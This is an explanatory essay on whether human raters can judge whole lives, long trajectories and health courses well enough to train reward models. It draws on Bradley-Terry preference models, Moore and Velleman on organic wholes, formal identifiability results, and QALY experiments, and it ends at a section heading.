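# Can human raters supply judgments of whole lives, worlds and long trajectories for training AI evaluators?

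## What raters are asked to judge, and why wholes are a special case

To help train AI systems, companies pay people, called raters, to compare a model's outputs. They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer, and then use its predictions to train the first model. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

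Suppose a rater compares two short replies to a user who has asked how to turn down a wedding invitation without giving offence. Reply A is warm, and reply B is correct but a little stiff. The rater picks A. Developers train a reward model on a hundred thousand choices of this kind. A year later, someone gives the model two long plans for a nurse of thirty-five, each covering whether to retrain, whether to move near her parents, when to have children and how much to save. The plan with the higher score will shape her next thirty years. The model will score both plans, because it can score any text. But no rater ever compared two thirty-year plans, and it is not obvious that a rater could have done so usefully.

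Whether people can judge a whole life, a society or a long course of action is mostly an empirical question. It rests on an older philosophical question about why judging the parts might not be enough.

### From choices to scores

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from Anthropic in which a rater converses with the model, receives two answers and marks which is better. Some early projects used an eight-point scale to record how much better one answer was, but the developers still reduced the rating to a binary signal before training, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. In a conversation of several turns, raters normally give a preference only on the last turn.

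To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_A - s_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks item A over item B, and s_A and s_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two items, each a single number. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Training adjusts the model's parameters over many pairs to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

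The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in the data is often just better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A model could therefore rank the nurse's two plans correctly without its scores showing that both were bad.

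The formula doesn't specify where a score comes from. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the method to deep learning, people compared segments of an artificial agent's behaviour, each a sequence of observations and actions. A segment's score was the sum of the rewards at each step, and the model assumes that the probability of a preference depends exponentially on that sum, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). Segments generally began from different states, which complicates the interpretation of a comparison, according to the 2017 paper. A rater may favour a segment because it started from a good position.

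Value is additive when one can score each part separately and add the scores. *Separability*, a chapter of lecture notes on utility, illustrates this with flat-hunting. If a size of 40 square metres scores 1, a central location scores 2 and a rent of £500 scores −1, the flat is worth 2. While this is tolerable for flats, it fails for wine if someone likes a glass now and then but not every day, because the value of tonight's glass depends on whether they had one yesterday and will have one tomorrow.

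### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought failures of this kind occur throughout ethics. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", he claimed that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts".

Moore's example is the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought has great value. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness by itself cannot have much value either, because it is present whenever anyone is aware of anything, and many such states have very little value. The object cannot always explain their low value, since it may be almost perfectly neutral. The two small values do not add up to a large one, so the large value must belong to the combination.

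Moore called such a whole organic, meaning only that its value differs in amount from the sum of the values of its parts. The whole can be worse or better than that sum. Two bad things may form a whole much worse than their badness added together. Moore used punishment as an example of the opposite. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but he held that a wicked person's suffering makes the situation as a whole less bad than if the wickedness went unpunished. The difference in value is an interaction, a contribution that depends on two or more parts occurring together.

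In *Well-Being and Time*, J. David Velleman makes the corresponding claim about lives. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and improves through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and declines into misery. Even if every moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so that the sums of momentary well-being are equal, Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better.

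An opponent can reply that people who prefer the improving life are not sticking to the terms of the example, and silently assume that misery at seventy is worse than misery at seven. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks people asked for their reason would more likely say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. This is a guess about what people would say, and experiments on rated lives, which have produced findings on endings and duration, can test guesses of this kind. His argument doesn't depend much on the guess. He needs only that the preference is reasonable to entertain, since strict additivity rules it out in advance.

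Velleman thinks one life can be better than another even when both have the same upward trend and are equally good day by day. For example, two people each have ten bad years of marriage followed by contentment. One divorces, is happy with somebody else, and regards the ten years as wasted. The other stays, the relationship matures, and the bad years become the foundation of the good ones. In Velleman's view, the second life can be better because its bad years have been redeemed.

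Velleman goes further here than the philosopher Michael Slote, on whose essay he builds. Slote held that goods in the prime of life count for more than goods in childhood or old age. If that were all, a developer could have raters score each decade of the nurse's plan, give the middle decades more weight, and add up the scores. If Velleman is right, no such formula will work, because someone who knew how well off she was in every year, and in what order, would still need to know which events led to which before they could tell how good her life was.

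Philosophers disagree about whether a life's value is just the aggregate value of its moments. Atomists about well-being hold that it is. Guy Fletcher rejects atomism, but he gives a thought experiment that counts against valuing a life more because it improves over time. In it, you are near the end of a successful life and have lost all memory of the first half. You pay someone to investigate those years, and they call with the "good news" that the years were horrible, so your life got better after all. It would be strange to be pleased. Fletcher recognizes that this isn't a clean test, because a horrible first half also lowers the life's total value. Still, a developer who adds up ratings of parts sides with the atomists, probably without noticing.

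### Where the extra value sits

On a rival account of Moore's cases, the parts themselves change in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) compares the two accounts arithmetically. If one part has value a by itself and another has value b, then on Moore's account both keep those values when combined, and the whole has a further value c, for a total of a + b + c. On the rival account, the first part's value becomes a + c, and the total is the same.

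Moore rejected this because he thought that a thing's intrinsic value could not depend on its relations to other things. Velleman takes the same side about lives, though for a different reason. He holds that a happy adulthood may compensate for a wretched youth but does not make the youth any less wretched. Dorsey (2015) defends the other view, that an early triumph can be worth more, even at the time, if it leads to later success than if disgrace follows.

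The two accounts explain the same shortfall in ratings differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hard years are worth -5 by themselves, ten good years are worth 8, and the fact that the good years grew out of the hard ones adds another 4, for a total of 7. Raters who see each period alone give -5 and 8, which add up to 3. On Moore's account, the -5 is correct, and the missing 4 does not belong to any part, so no rating of a part will include it. On the rival account, the hard years were really worth -1, and the rater got them wrong but had no way of knowing better.

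The two accounts imply different remedies. If the rival account is right, a developer can tell the rater what came afterwards, the rater can revise -5 to -1, and adding works again. On Moore's account, the extra information should change nothing if the rater follows the instructions, so somebody has to rate the whole. In practice, raters given the full story might count the redemption twice, once in the hard years and once in the good ones, which would bring the sum to 11. The instruction "rate this part in context" does not specify which of these the rater should do.

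### The appeal of a holistic evaluator

One response is to use a holistic evaluator, a trained model that gives a whole outcome one overall score without adding up its parts or following any other fixed rule for combining them. It can score the redeemed marriage higher than the abandoned one even if every year in the two is equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this because it needs a number for each item but doesn't require that number to be a sum. Reward models for chat already work this way on single replies.

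But a model that can represent an interaction still has to learn it from data. An exercise in *Separability* shows how much there may be to learn. If someone cares about ten independent yes-or-no features of the world, there are 1,024 possible combinations. If value is additive, ten numbers are enough, one for each feature, counting its absence as zero. Without additivity, each combination may need its own number. A developer who drops the assumption of additivity therefore needs training data to supply the information that the assumption had made unnecessary. A language model may fill some of the gap from the biographies and novels it was trained on earlier, but then its view of a good life comes from writers rather than raters.

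Preference data are thin even for ordinary assistants, where Lambert describes them as capturing "a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions". He still defends the method, and stresses that judging is far easier than producing. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A reader can take in both and form an opinion within a minute. It is much less clear that judging would be as easy if the items were two accounts of thirty years.

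The same lecture gives a reason to expect that it will not. Giving each item a single score makes sense if preferences obey certain axioms. One of these is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. According to Lambert, raters' preferences drift during and after labelling, shift with the framing, and can become intransitive when the items are complex. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three choices, but training will still produce scores.

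### Seeing the whole and judging the whole

We therefore need to ask separately whether the rater sees the whole and, if so, whether the rater can judge it.

A rater who sees one reply from a long conversation, or one decade of the nurse's plan, has only an excerpt. If the value depends on something outside the excerpt, even a skilled and well-meaning rater needs to see more to judge it. How much one can infer from ratings of many overlapping excerpts is a mathematical question. Even a rater who reads both plans in full sees only descriptions of thirty years that have not happened yet, and a page about a marriage leaves out nearly all of the marriage.

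Raters can judge badly even when they have all the information they need. They may skim, average the parts, judge by the last page alone, or give the opposite answer a week later. A holistic evaluator trained on raters who average the parts will tend to do the same, even if its architecture could represent more than an average.

Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. If ratings of excerpts disagree with ratings of the whole in an experiment, the excerpts lack something that affected the raters, but the ratings of the whole may still be wrong. And if people turn out to judge whole lives erratically, a developer would not necessarily do better with excerpts.

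## Formal results: what ratings of parts can reveal about a whole

Suppose that raters never tire, never contradict themselves and report exactly what they value. A developer can collect as many ratings as she likes, but each rater sees only an excerpt. How much she can work out about the value of the whole depends on how the parts combine. Three invented ways of valuing a life with three stages (youth, middle age and old age) show the range of possibilities.

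### Three ways to value a life

Suppose we score each stage of a life from 0 to 10 for how well it goes, and give later stages more weight by multiplying the score for youth by 1, for middle age by 2 and for old age by 3. A life that climbs from 2 to 5 to 8 gets 2 + 10 + 24 = 36. A life that falls from 8 to 5 to 2 gets 8 + 10 + 6 = 24, although the unweighted scores add up to 15 in both.

Value is still additive here. A rater who sees one stage, and knows which stage it is, can state its contribution exactly, and the developer can add up the three contributions. The rater needs to know the stage because a happy year at age nine has a different multiplier from one at seventy-nine. Velleman needed the example of the redeemed marriage to show that a life is an organic unity, because a preference for rising lives does not prove it by itself.

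Suppose that late success adds value only if it redeems early hardship. Hardship in youth lowers a life's value by 5. Success in old age adds 4 after a hard youth and nothing after an easy one, and middle age makes no difference. A life with an easy youth is then worth 0 with or without late success, while one with a hard youth is worth -5 without it and -1 with it.

Raters might instead see one labelled stage at a time, with half of all youths hard and half of all old ages successful, independently of each other. A rater who sees a successful old age doesn't know what came before, so her best estimate is the average of the two possibilities, 0 and -1, which is -0.5. For an unsuccessful old age the average is -2.5. Success therefore appears to add 2 to any life, and by the same reasoning hardship appears to subtract 3. Raters with quite different values, who started every life at -1, subtracted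 3 for hardship and added 2 for success, would give identical ratings. The developer couldn't tell which kind of rater she had hired, however many single-stage ratings she collected. If she had hired the first kind and assumed additivity, her model would be wrong by 1 about each of the four lives.

A rater who sees youth and old age together settles the matter at once. But a two-stage excerpt can't show that pair if it is a continuous clip, like the segments in the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, because middle age comes between them. With clips, the distance between the interacting parts therefore matters as well as their number.

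The third way of valuing a life is much worse for the developer. Each stage is of type A or type B, and the whole is good only if the number of As is even. Nobody values lives this way, but a double agent's loyalty has the same structure. If he changes sides in each A stage and stays put in each B stage, he ends up on the side where he started only if the number of As is even.

Of the eight possible lives, four are good: BBB, AAB, ABA and BAA. Whichever two stages a rater sees, one version of the missing stage makes the life good and the other makes it bad. If A and B are equally common and the stages are independent, the probability that the life is good stays at one half. Every two-stage excerpt therefore deserves the same rating, and a rater who has to choose between two of them can only choose at random. If nine stages in ten were B, a rater who saw two Bs could call the life good with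 90% confidence, but she would mostly be guessing about the stage she hadn't seen.

### Counting what excerpts leave open

The examples generalise. If each part of a whole is either present or absent, one can write any assignment of values as a sum of contributions: a baseline, a contribution from each part, one from each pair, one from each triple, and so on. For three parts,

V = c0 + c1·x1 + c2·x2 + c3·x3 + c12·x1·x2 + c13·x1·x3 + c23·x2·x3 + c123·x1·x2·x3

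where each x is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. In the redemption case c1 is -5, c13 is 4 and everything else is zero.

Suppose that each excerpt shows k parts and that raters average over what they can't see, with presence and absence equally likely and the parts independent. Recode presence as +1 and absence as -1, and take the product of any k + 1 parts. Every excerpt hides at least one of these parts. A hidden part is +1 as often as -1, so the product averages to zero whatever the excerpt shows. Adding any multiple of this product to the value of every whole would therefore leave all the ratings unchanged. This means that ratings of k parts can't determine the joint contributions of more than k parts, even if raters see every possible excerpt. The double agent is the case where k is 2 and the value depends only on a product of three parts.

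The result is the same if raters treat parts they can't see as absent. Every product that includes a hidden part is then zero, so the ratings again omit the larger contributions.

Showing raters the whole removes this obstacle but leaves the problem of quantity. For a whole with 20 present-or-absent parts, the developer has to learn this many numbers, including the baseline:

| Largest group of parts that can interact | Numbers to learn |
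|---|---|
| None (value is additive) | 21 |
| Two | 211 |
| Three | 1,351 |
| Four | 6,196 |
| No limit | 1,048,576 |

Developers can't collect good data on a million combinations, so they need an assumption that reduces the number. One option is sparseness, which means that nearly all the contributions are zero. If 30 of the 1,048,576 are nonzero, identifying them takes about 490 yes-or-no answers in principle, plus more to find their sizes. Sparseness reduces the number of ratings but doesn't shorten the excerpts. The double agent's value is about as sparse as possible, with only a baseline and one product in the recoded form, but a rater still has to see his whole life.

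Another candidate is smoothness, the assumption that changing one part changes the value of the whole only a little. It rules out cases like the double agent, whose life goes from good to bad with one more change of sides. If value is smooth enough, contributions from large groups of parts must be small, and ignoring them does little harm.

Both assumptions have some support. Most days of a life could be swapped for similar ones without much loss. People also pick up their values from limited experience and can explain many of them in a few words, which would be odd if those values consisted of a million unrelated numbers. *Separability* gives another reason to expect few numbers. If someone's preferences over a list of attributes are not additive, the list probably omits something they fundamentally care about. For example, someone who likes steady pleasure wants steadiness as well as pleasure,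 so their preferences may become additive once steadiness is on the list.

These reasons are not conclusive. A developer could add "hardship was redeemed" to her list of attributes, but a rater would have to look at youth and old age together to say whether it was true. A short description doesn't guarantee small interactions either, since "the number of As is even" is short but depends on all the parts together. Values are also sometimes far from smooth. If a woman learns at seventy that her closest friend had been informing on her to the police for decades, the value of many good afternoons changes at once. But even a change like this need not involve interactions among large groups of parts. If the betrayal spoils each of 19 afternoons separately, the damage can be described with 19 pairs, each consisting of the betrayal and one afternoon.

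How far human values contain interactions among many parts is an empirical question that no proof can settle, but mathematics can supply a test. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that additive scores can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences are strongly separable, meaning that the ranking of two lives never depends on the stages they share. The theorem, which *Separability* explains, requires at least three attributes and preferences that are transitive and cover every pair. The redemption case fails the test, because late success improves a life after a hard youth but makes no difference after an easy one. Researchers have tested additivity on real preferences about health, and audits of raters are relevant to whether judges use interactions at all.

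Rankings can hide an interaction. Suppose a life's value is the product of its three stage scores, all of them positive. On that scale the stages interact, since a good old age adds more to a life that was already going well. But the logarithm of the product is a sum, and it ranks every life in the same order, so choices alone can't distinguish the product from the sum. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula does distinguish them, because it estimates the size of a difference from how often raters choose each item, but this relies on an assumption about how raters make errors.

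### From short clips to endless futures

Excerpts of behaviour also leave out what happens after they end. A rater might watch only a few seconds of a robot's movements, while most of the value in a long course of action may come later. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that comparisons of finite clips can determine a person's preferences between endless futures, provided that two axioms hold.

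The setting is the usual one in reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and takes an action. A partial trajectory is a finite run of states and actions. The person's preferences between endless trajectories, or between gambles over them, are what ultimately matter, but nobody could take in two endless trajectories and compare them.

Under Axiom 1, there is a reward function r that assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and the person prefers whichever endless future has the higher expected total reward. Endless totals may be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy compare totals that discount later rewards, then let the discount shrink towards zero.

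Under Axiom 2, the person has some belief, which may be false, about how events continue after a clip ends. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that begins with that clip and continues as they believe it would.

Given both axioms, some pair of functions r and V accounts for all the person's choices between clips, when each clip gets the score

r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)

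Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and V measures how promising the final state looks. By the theorem, whenever r and V together fit all the person's choices between clips, r alone ranks endless futures as the person does. The person's beliefs about what happens next go into V, so the developer can discard V and keep r even if those beliefs were wrong.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A one-step clip that ends at the left edge of a grid has a smaller total penalty than a two-step clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, but most people would prefer the longer clip. Someone with the same goal who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right might prefer the shorter one.

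Marklund and Van Roy tested how quickly the method works by simulating two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-cell grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the experimenters had made the task harder by removing paths that ended in the same cell. The simulated people chose using the formula that the method assumes, so the experiment is evidence about how much data the method needs, not about real raters.

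An organic unity violates Axiom 1. Let the state be the current stage of life. In the redemption case, the reward for late success has to be higher than the reward for late failure, because success is better than failure after a hard youth. But the two rewards also have to be equal, because success makes no difference after an easy youth. No function r can meet both requirements. Even the simple case in which later stages count for more satisfies the axiom only if the state includes the person's age, because otherwise rearranging the stages would not change the total.

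Marklund and Van Roy assume Axiom 1 without arguing for it, so that they can concentrate on the rest of the theory. In their closing remarks, they call the assumption that reward depends on an observed state a strong one, though they think it could be relaxed. Most work on learning from human feedback also adds up rewards step by step, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists only a few exceptions.

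Axiom 2 requires that, in the person's picture of the future, the share of time the world spends in each state over the long run does not depend on where the clip ended. Someone who thinks a society could settle permanently into either freedom or tyranny, depending on the next decade, violates this condition.

### Putting the past into the state

If the value of success depends on what came before, one can repair Axiom 1 by including the past in the state. A state that contained the entire history would satisfy the axiom for any life of limited length, because one could give zero reward at every stage until the last, and then a reward equal to the value of the whole life.

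This works mathematically, but it doesn't help the developer, because learning the final reward requires a rating of a complete life, which she had hoped to avoid. The number of states also grows very fast. With two kinds of stage, a life of 20 stages has 2,097,150 possible histories, counting unfinished ones. If histories can grow forever, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because Marklund and Van Roy assume a finite number of states. Still, it sometimes makes sense to define preferences over full histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this so that one can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

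Usually the state needs to record much less than the whole history. In the redemption case it only has to record whether the youth was hard. More surprisingly, the double agent case also requires only one remembered fact, which side he is on now. A rater who sees only his last stage and a note saying "currently on the other side" can judge the outcome perfectly, even though no two-stage excerpt could reveal the interaction.

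Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that one typically doesn't know in advance which parts of the history matter, and try to learn them. ("Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on the past as well as the present.) In one of their tasks, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has first picked up a key. The recorded state contains only the agent's position, so whether it has the key can be determined only from its past. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on total scores for trajectories. The networks could accurately reconstruct both the hidden facts and the rewards.

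This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. A program supplied the scores, because experiments with people are expensive. Early and colleagues also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough for each task, and set the memory to that size. Most importantly for lives and societies, the networks learned what to remember from scores that each covered a complete trajectory.

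*Preference Transformer* (2023) fits a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards to real people's preferences between segments of behaviour. This can capture interactions within a segment, but it still cannot account for events before the segment began.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that tasks with history-dependent rewards may be the norm. It proposes that an agent learn such a reward as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states, by running experiments on its environment. A robot can repeat a task with and without a key as often as necessary, but a developer who wants to know whether hardship can turn out to be worthwhile can only vary descriptions of lives.

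The number of comparisons needed depends on how many facts about the past the state must include. In Marklund and Van Roy's grid, the learner had to estimate a reward and a value of V for each of 25 cells, and it used an average of 300 comparisons for each of these 50 numbers. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of states. Adding ten such facts would raise the total to 51,200 numbers, which would require about 15 million comparisons at the same rate. This estimate is rough because a neural network doesn't estimate each number separately, so it may need far fewer comparisons. But it saves data by treating similar histories alike, which is another form of smoothness assumption.

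The histories in the data also have to be distinguishable. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes guarantees for a related problem, in which the past affects both what happens next and what it is worth. The amount of data required depends on a measure of how distinguishable the histories are, and the guarantees assume that this measure is not too close to zero. Two marriages that look alike for ten years and differ only in why the couple stayed together would be hard to distinguish.

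### How raters fill in what they don't see

The results so far assume ideal raters, but real raters do not simply add up what is on the screen. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use the usual step-by-step sum, but say that its advantage is mathematical convenience rather than well-evidenced psychology. People may judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, or by something that nearly happened.

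Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, put this to the test. They compare two accounts of how people choose between segments. On the usual account, people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. On the rival account, they prefer the segment with the lower regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

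regret = V*(start) - (sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that an agent could still collect from a state by acting perfectly. For example, in one segment a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash and scrapes the wall. The scrape costs something and the imminent crash has cost nothing so far, so the first segment has the higher partial return. The second has the lower regret, and Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer it.

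For the experiment, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the route of a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost a little for driving and gained a little for coins. Participants learned the rules as dollar amounts, practised on other maps, and then drove the van twice on the map used in the experiment. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

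Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end (rank correlation of at least 0.3). Regret also predicted the choices better overall, with a prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. These scores correspond roughly to giving the choices people made a probability of 57% with regret and 54% with partial return, so neither account explains most of what people did.

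The result shows that a rating of an excerpt is partly a rating of things outside it, but not that people infer those things well. The participants could see the whole map, knew the payoffs and had driven the route, so they were in a good position to judge where the van was heading. Someone who reads one decade of the nurse's plan has no comparable view of the rest. The analysis also combined the start and end of each segment into a single difference, so it can't separate the effect of the expected future from the effect of allowing for a lucky or unlucky start.

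Filling in the missing parts does not avoid the counting result either. In the redemption case, the raters filled in the missing youth with an average, which made success appear to be worth 2 to everyone.

A rater's estimate of what follows a clip can also mislead a learner that ignores it. In a small example from Marklund and Van Roy, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5 from the same state. The clip with the worse action happens to end in a state whose prospects the rater puts at 1, while the other clip ends in a state the rater puts at -1. The totals are 1 and -0.5, so the rater tends to prefer the clip with the worse action. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a model that assumes partial return will assign the worse action a higher reward. In the van experiment, however, both accounts led to near-optimal driving when Knox and colleagues trained on larger sets of preferences.

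*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that more than one reward function can usually explain the same feedback. How much this matters depends partly on whether preferences are assumed to reflect regret or partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but they give several counterexamples for partial return. If every step towards a goal has a reward of -1, the best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns 1 and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The added points cancel when raters compare two segments of equal length, so no preference changes. Similarly, a developer who assumed partial return and only asked raters to compare one decade with another could not learn whether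 it is better to live for more decades.

Knox and colleagues point out that the most prominent applications to language models used segments only one step long. Under partial return, one-step comparisons contain no information about how heavily to discount later rewards. The regret account avoids both problems, but it assumes that raters can recognise the best available course of action. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption will hold less well where raters have less expertise, and hardly anyone has expertise in judging which of two thirty-year plans will turn out better.

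## Experiments on health: do ratings of separate states predict ratings of a whole course?

Health economists have spent decades testing whether the value people give a whole course of health, such as the sixteen years after a cancer operation, equals the sum of the values they give its parts. They test this because their standard measure of benefit assumes it.

The measure is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, as the overview *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, and a year in any other state generally falls between the two. To value a course of health, an analyst multiplies the weight of each state by the number of years spent in it and adds up the results. Suppose that after an operation for breast cancer a woman lives for five years in moderate health, then ten in good health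 and one in bad health before she dies. With invented weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, the course is worth

(5 × 0.7) + (10 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.3) = 12.8 QALYs

The total would be the same if the bad year came first.

The weights come from ratings. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in a state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. If the two seem equally good when p is 0.9, the state's weight is 0.9. In the time trade-off, a person compares a longer life in the state with a shorter one in full health. Someone who thinks that eight years in full health are as good as ten in the state gives it a weight of 0.8. Researchers also use a rating scale, on which people mark a state between the worst and the best they can imagine.

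All these methods also work on a whole course. A researcher can ask how many years in full health would be as good as the woman's sixteen years taken together, and compare the answer with the sum.

### Adding up the states

Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, interviewed 121 pregnant women who were choosing between two prenatal tests, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling. The women rated separate outcomes that could follow the decision and whole sequences of those outcomes. A woman's ratings of the outcomes did not easily predict her ratings of the sequences, but the sequences' average ratings were much more predictable. Regression models explained 85% or 82% of the variation in the sequences' mean scores on the rating scale, depending on how the researchers anchored the scale.

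This is weaker support for the QALY than it may seem, because the weights in a regression are whichever ones fit the data best. Towers's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The Valuation of Health Outcomes Data from Clinical Trials*, points out that the regression did not weight each outcome by how long it lasted, as the QALY does. The women's average ratings were close to some weighted sum, but not necessarily the one health economists use.

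Other studies compared the QALY sum with ratings of the whole course, with conflicting results about the gap. Richardson, Hall and Salkeld (1996), in *The measurement of utility in multiphase health states*, used a course like the one in the example, with five moderate years, ten good ones and a bad one before death. They concluded that ratings of the separate states could not be combined to estimate the value of the whole. For most of the 63 people in the study, the sum was higher than the direct rating, according to Towers, and the researchers suspected that dread was partly responsible. Lowering the last year's weight from 0.3 to 0 would take only 0.3 off the total of 12.8, but dreading that year may also make the ten good years worse than a separate rating of "good health" suggests.

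MacKeigan and colleagues (1999), whose study Towers also reviews, found no significant difference. Their 101 participants judged courses of type II diabetes that worsened over 30 years, much more gradually than the cancer in the earlier study.

In *Does the whole equal the sum of the parts?* (Brazier, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), 49 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a condition whose symptoms come and go, used the standard gamble to value five states and four courses. Spending less time with symptoms raised the value of a course by less than the sum of the state values implied, though the differences were small. The patients may have cared about the order of good and bad periods, or paid little attention to how long the symptoms lasted. If they neglected time, the sum is probably a better guide to their interests than their ratings of the whole course.

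The gap was more consistent in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of the Standard Quality-Adjusted Life Year Model* (Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, 2021), which compared the standard sum with the annual profile model. That model gives a single value to a whole year, including any illness in it. Using the time trade-off, 82 people valued six conditions that come in episodes, four of them short. For five of the six, including all the short ones, the standard sum was higher than the value people gave the year directly. The average difference was 0.04, or about two weeks of full health. This is large for a short illness, since two weeks in a state no better than death would lower the sum for a year by only 0.038.

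Janssen and colleagues also found that raters agreed more about whole years (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about separate states (0.18). Only 6% of people had difficulty imagining the whole years, compared with 21% for the states. An earlier study, *Feasibility and reliability of the annual profile method* (Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, 2008), reported coefficients for retest consistency of 0.90 on a rating scale and 0.72 on the time trade-off. So a whole is not always harder to judge than its parts. But a year with one kind of illness is much less to judge than a whole life, and raters can also agree because they all use the same shortcut.

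The results of Towers's own studies depended on the disease. For irritable bowel syndrome, the sums were more logically consistent than the direct ratings and closer to people's rankings of the courses. For aortic aneurysms, where people had to weigh long-term survival against immediate risks, the direct ratings agreed better with other measures. Towers saw signs that people used shortcuts to value whole courses, and worried that the task had overloaded them.

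### Order and context

The standard sum ignores the order of health states, so it must be wrong if a course's value depends on that order. Krabbe and Bonsel (1998), in *Sequence Effects, Health Profiles, and the QALY Model*, had 104 students value thirteen health states with two versions of the time trade-off. They found a small but distinct effect of order for the group, after allowing for a tendency to care less about the distant future. According to Towers, most of the students were unaffected by order, and the rest wanted either the better health early or a happy ending.

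Neither preference necessarily involves an interaction between periods, since values can still add up when some periods count for more than others. An effect of order is evidence against a sum that weights every period equally, and a developer could fix that sum by changing the weights.

Jacko, Sainfort and Kongnakorn, in *Preference Measurement for Multistate Health Profiles*, found larger gaps in experiments from 2004 and 2005. One group of 92 students used a rating scale and another of 78 used the time trade-off. They judged courses of four states, both state by state and as wholes. These are the average values of four 40-year courses, expressed as years of full health:

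| Course | Rating scale: sum | Rating scale: whole | Time trade-off: sum | Time trade-off: whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 24.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| Gradual improvement | 24.2 | 26.2 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Steep decline | 21.1 | 18.6 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Steep improvement | 21.1 | 10.8 | 27.5 | 24.7 |

Students who used the rating scale gave a steep improvement only half the value of its parts. They also scored lifetimes of decline higher than lifetimes of improvement, whereas the time trade-off, on average, gave improvement the higher value. When the rating scale was used for a four-year illness instead of a lifetime, improvement scored higher than decline. The students may have expected health to fade with age and taken a lifetime of improvement to mean a miserable youth, but this would not explain why the time trade-off gave the opposite order for the same kinds of lifetime.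 A developer who trained an evaluator on the rating-scale scores would get a different view of a good life from one who used the time trade-off results.

In a version of "rate this part in context", the students in the same experiments rated each state again after reading which state came immediately before it. On the rating scale, the context changed the average score in 13 of 24 cases. But the sums of these new ratings were not consistently closer to the ratings of the whole, which suggests that judging states out of context is not the only problem with sums.

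Jacko and colleagues also tested whether the ratings in context predicted which of two courses a student preferred when both contained the same states in a different order. The predictions were right in 36% to 70% of cases, depending on the pair, and the six figures average 52.5%. Jacko and colleagues find this more encouraging than the figures seem to warrant, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was limited, though, because the students knew only the previous state and not the rest of the course.

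### Why a gap is hard to interpret

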